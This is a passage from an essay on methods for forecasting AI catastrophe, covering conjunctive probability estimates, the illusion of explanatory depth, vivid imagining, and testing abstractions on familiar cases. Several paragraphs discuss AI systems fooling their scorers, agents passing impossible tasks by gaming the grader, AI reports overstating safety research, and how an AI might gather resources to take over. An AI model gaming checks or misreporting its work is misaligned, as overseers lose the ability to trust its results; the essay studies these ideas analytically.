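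Soares's own estimates also depended on the format. He got 77% with Carlsmith's three premises and 69% with the six. But he and Carlsmith differed by a factor of 13 when both used the six premises, so the format can't be the main reason for their disagreement. Splitting the estimate did help to locate the disagreement. They differed most over how hard it is to make such systems safe and whether expensive failures would grow into a complete loss of control.

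The same method can give the opposite impression if survival requires several steps. As an illustration, Soares supposed that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare (50%), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research culture (60%). Multiplying these probabilities gives only a 22.5% chance of survival. *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (Soares, 2022) argued along these lines that ruin was more than 90% likely, because failure at any one of several tasks would be enough to cause it.

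Carlsmith answered that people might survive without all three. He also noted that some predictions do have many required parts, such as getting struck by lightning during a shark attack shortly after winning the lottery. Forecasters have to decide case by case which description fits, but they can check their estimates for consistency. If someone's step-by-step estimates are 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival, 72.5% is unaccounted for, so at least one list of steps leaves out ways for its outcome to happen or has probabilities that are too low.

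### Explaining how something would work

A forecaster can also try to explain how an outcome would come about. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, had 198 Americans rate how well they understood policies such as a flat tax or a trading system for carbon emissions. When participants then tried to explain step by step how two of the policies worked, their rating fell from 3.82 to 3.45 on a seven-point scale. Those who rated their positions both before and after explaining also became slightly more moderate, with their average distance from the neutral midpoint falling from 1.41 to 1.28 out of a possible 3.

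In a second experiment, some people gave reasons for their position instead of explaining the mechanism, and their sense of understanding fell less. Fernbach and colleagues thought this was because people can give reasons by appealing to a value or a feeling, while explaining the mechanism exposes gaps in their knowledge.

The moderating effect did not replicate. In *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* (2021), Crawford and Ruscio repeated the later experiments in three preregistered studies with 306, 405 and 343 people. People again reported less understanding after trying to explain a policy, but their positions were as extreme as before. In *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism* (2024), Walker, Zhang and Cheng studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who explained their understanding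 of a policy held more extreme positions.

Even a reliable moderating effect would not have shown that people became more accurate, because the moderate position may be wrong. Explaining is still useful for finding gaps in understanding. Someone who expects AI to take over could try to write down how it would get money, computers and human help, and someone who expects companies to stop it could try to write down who would notice and what they would switch off. Both would probably become less confident that they understand the subject, but they might not change their forecasts.

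### Imagining the future vividly

Imagining the future vividly makes people more patient. In 2010 Jan Peters and Christian Büchel offered people a choice between €20 at once and a larger sum later. People were more willing to wait for the larger sum when the offer came with a reminder of something they had planned for around that time, such as a holiday. Psychologists call this kind of imagining episodic future thinking, and many later experiments have found the same effect.

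A common formula for choosing between sooner and later rewards values an amount A after a delay D at A / (1 + kD), where a higher k means more impatience. Suppose someone can have €20 now or €40 in 30 days. If k is 0.05 per day, the €40 feels worth €16 today, and the person takes the €20. If imagining the later date lowers k to 0.03, the €40 feels worth about €21, and the person waits. The person now values the later payment more, but has learned nothing about whether it will arrive.

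Patience could matter for AI policy, since precautions require sacrifices now and bring benefits later. But patience doesn't make someone a better forecaster, and imagining an event can distort a person's estimate of its probability. In 1978 John Carroll reported that people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 presidential election thought a Ford victory more likely, and people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning thought the same of Carter, though neither group had new evidence about either man's chances. Someone who pictures an AI takeover, or a world that AI has made rich and peaceful, should expect that outcome to seem more likely afterward.

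### Testing an abstraction on familiar cases

Hanson's advice to vet abstractions also uses concrete detail, but takes it from cases whose outcomes people already know. *Vet Abstractions* gives general suggestions, which a forecaster could turn into five steps:

1. State the idea so that a familiar case could contradict it.
2. Choose cases before looking up how they turned out, and include some in which the idea might fail.
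3. Work out what separates the successes from the failures.
4. Add that condition to the idea and try it on new cases.
5. Apply the idea to the distant subject, and list what the familiar cases lacked.

A common worry about AI is that a system trained to get high scores will learn to fool whoever gives them. This worry may rest on the overly broad idea that anyone who gains from a score will cheat to raise it. Teachers and schools can gain from better test results, and in 2003 Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary-school classrooms each year. Sprinters also have a strong incentive to improve their times, but few try to fool the clock, which is very hard to do.

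These cases suggest that cheating is common when it is easier than doing the work and unlikely to be discovered. The Hugging Face attack fits the first condition, because some of the agents had impossible tasks and could pass only by fooling the scorer. A fairer test would use new cases, such as models given hard but possible tasks, some with strong checks and some with weak ones.

The idea predicts trouble when people give future AI systems work that people can't check, such as research on making the next system safe. The systems' reports may make the research look better than it is. Researchers could test this soon by giving systems problems to which the researchers secretly know the answers. The idea doesn't imply that an AI would try to take over the world. That claim would need a further argument about what the AI wants besides a good score. Also, no cheat in the familiar cases is much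 more capable than the people checking the work.

This exercise replaced a sweeping claim with a narrower one that researchers can test. It is unknown whether the exercise generally makes forecasts more accurate. Hanson cites no trial of his advice, and the trials of probability training and of considering the opposite tested different procedures. A commenter on Hanson's post objected to his further suggestion that people listen to ageing polymaths when they question an abstraction. The commenter wrote that respected polymaths ran medicine before the twentieth century and got almost everything wrong.

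### Detail that can be checked

Detail is most likely to make a forecast more accurate when it helps people find and correct errors. Forecasters can compare dated milestones with what happens, use familiar cases to see where an idea fails, and list both good and bad outcomes to check whether their probabilities add up. The argument for all three methods is good, but no experiment has shown that they improve forecasts of AI catastrophe.

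Vivid imagining mainly changes how much people care about the future, while explaining a mechanism mainly changes how well they think they understand it. Both effects may be worthwhile, but they aren't reasons to change a probability estimate. A single vivid scenario or a list of ways to reach only one outcome can make a forecast worse, and so can a long chain of steps if the forecaster treats them as independent. A forecaster can write down a probability for the ending of a scenario like "AI 2027" before reading it, then write an equally detailed story with the opposite ending after reading it. If their probability has risen and they can't name a fact that raised it, they should return to their original estimate.
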